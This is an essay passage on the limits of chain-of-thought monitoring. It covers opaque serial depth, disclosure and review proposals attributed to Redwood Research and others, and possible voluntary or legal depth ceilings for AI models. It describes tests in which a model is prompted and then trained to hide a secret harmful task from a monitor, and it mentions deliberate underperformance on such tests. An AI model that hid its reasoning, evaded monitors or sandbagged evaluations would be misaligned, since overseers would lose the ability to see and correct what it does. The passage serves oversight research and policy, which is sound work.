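Some people at OpenAI have responded to criticism of Astra by saying that chain-of-thought monitoring isn't a long-term solution anyway, and that researchers should work on reading hidden states directly. *What is neuralese?*, a post published the day after The Information's report, accepts that monitoring is imperfect but objects to giving up one of the few working defences before a replacement exists. It compares the choice to hiring for a high-stakes job, where an employer can interview the candidate now or wait for scientists who may one day decode intentions from brain scans. The post argues that no employer would drop the interview, and that even with working scans an employer would want both.

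The decoding studies support this reply. They recover sums from small models, and none tests whether a reader could spot a harmful plan that a model was trying to hide. Readable reasoning also helps researchers build decoders that could replace it, because they can check a decoder's output against it, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with written solutions.

Still, the people who expect monitoring to fade are right that a low depth limit can't prevent drift. Even Korbak and colleagues say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability from training a model's reasoning directly, since they find it plausible that such training could make the model much safer. Looping improves performance and saves storage but offers no comparable safety benefit, so a developer who gives up monitorability for it needs another way to keep the model safe.

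### Making depth a condition

The least demanding response is for developers to state the depth limit as a condition of their safety arguments and check it again for every model. A developer who relies on monitoring would record how much computation the model can do without writing it out, how much a dangerous plan is likely to need, and what would invalidate the argument. A change in the loop count, a shared KV cache or a hidden link between tokens would each require a new assessment. Korbak and colleagues similarly recommend that a developer who releases a model with a new architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought explain the decision in the system card.

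Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting more than the depth a model uses every day, including the greatest depth at which it could readily run and still perform well. That would answer Greenblatt's question about adjustable depth. Companies would also need to test the model without chain of thought, since better training can increase what a model does in the same number of layers. The main weakness of this approach is that the company checks its own work.

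Redwood Research proposes that developers regularly publish the rough range of computational depths per token across their general-purpose models, and that outside reviewers check these claims. The range would cover all such models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It would include internal prototypes, so that scientists could study a new architecture before its release. The reviewers wouldn't necessarily have to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who could also report false claims to them in confidence. Companies would also disclose whether their agents communicate through hidden states.

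Because depth is only a proxy for monitorability, the proposal also calls for direct evidence of monitorability, with outside reviews about every six months and possibly whenever a new design greatly increases depth. In one type of test, a model receives an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it. Researchers would first ask the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. The training also guards against a model that deliberately does badly on the test.

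Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research also asks companies to disclose roughly how much of their research goes into such designs. If OpenAI had followed this plan, outsiders could have learned how Astra's depth compared with that of an open model and that of Astra's predecessor. But the plan depends on companies agreeing to let reviewers in, and it sets no maximum depth.

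### Limits and laws

A voluntary limit would go further, but it would have to specify a number. OpenAI has said that it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit, but it hasn't published that limit. *What is neuralese?* reports that some researchers feared a gradual erosion, in which every step technically respects earlier promises until no important safeguard is left. A published number would make such erosion harder.

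The number would also have to come with a counting method. Roger counts 400 operations for GPT-3, but the formula of Sheffield and colleagues gives about 8,000 because it includes the small steps inside each layer. A company that promised to stay below 100,000 operations could loop a model of GPT-3's depth 250 times by Roger's count but only 12 times by theirs.

A voluntary limit also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore it. *What is neuralese?* predicts that companies will continue towards fully hidden reasoning unless employees resist or governments pass "regulations with teeth". A national law would bind every developer in the country but not those elsewhere, and it could give inspectors access to internal models.

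Opaque serial depth is in some ways well suited to a legal limit, since a developer can calculate it before training and the most worrying designs score far higher than the rest. Under Sheffield and colleagues' method, open models that reason in text score below 17,000, while a 100-layer model that passes its final hidden state between tokens would score about 9 million after 1,000 tokens. A legal ceiling of 100,000 would leave ordinary models room to grow and rule out long hidden recurrence. But it would also allow a 100-layer model to loop 11 times, which is far more than Astra's reported depth and could be enough for some dangerous plans. A much lower ceiling would rule out such models but might also penalise harmless designs like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose normalisation procedure inflates its score.

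A ceiling on depth also wouldn't protect the legibility of the text, because the depth score stays the same when a chain of thought turns into gibberish. Lawmakers could require tests of monitorability as well, but they would have to decide how accurate a monitor needs to be, which Korbak and colleagues list as an open question.
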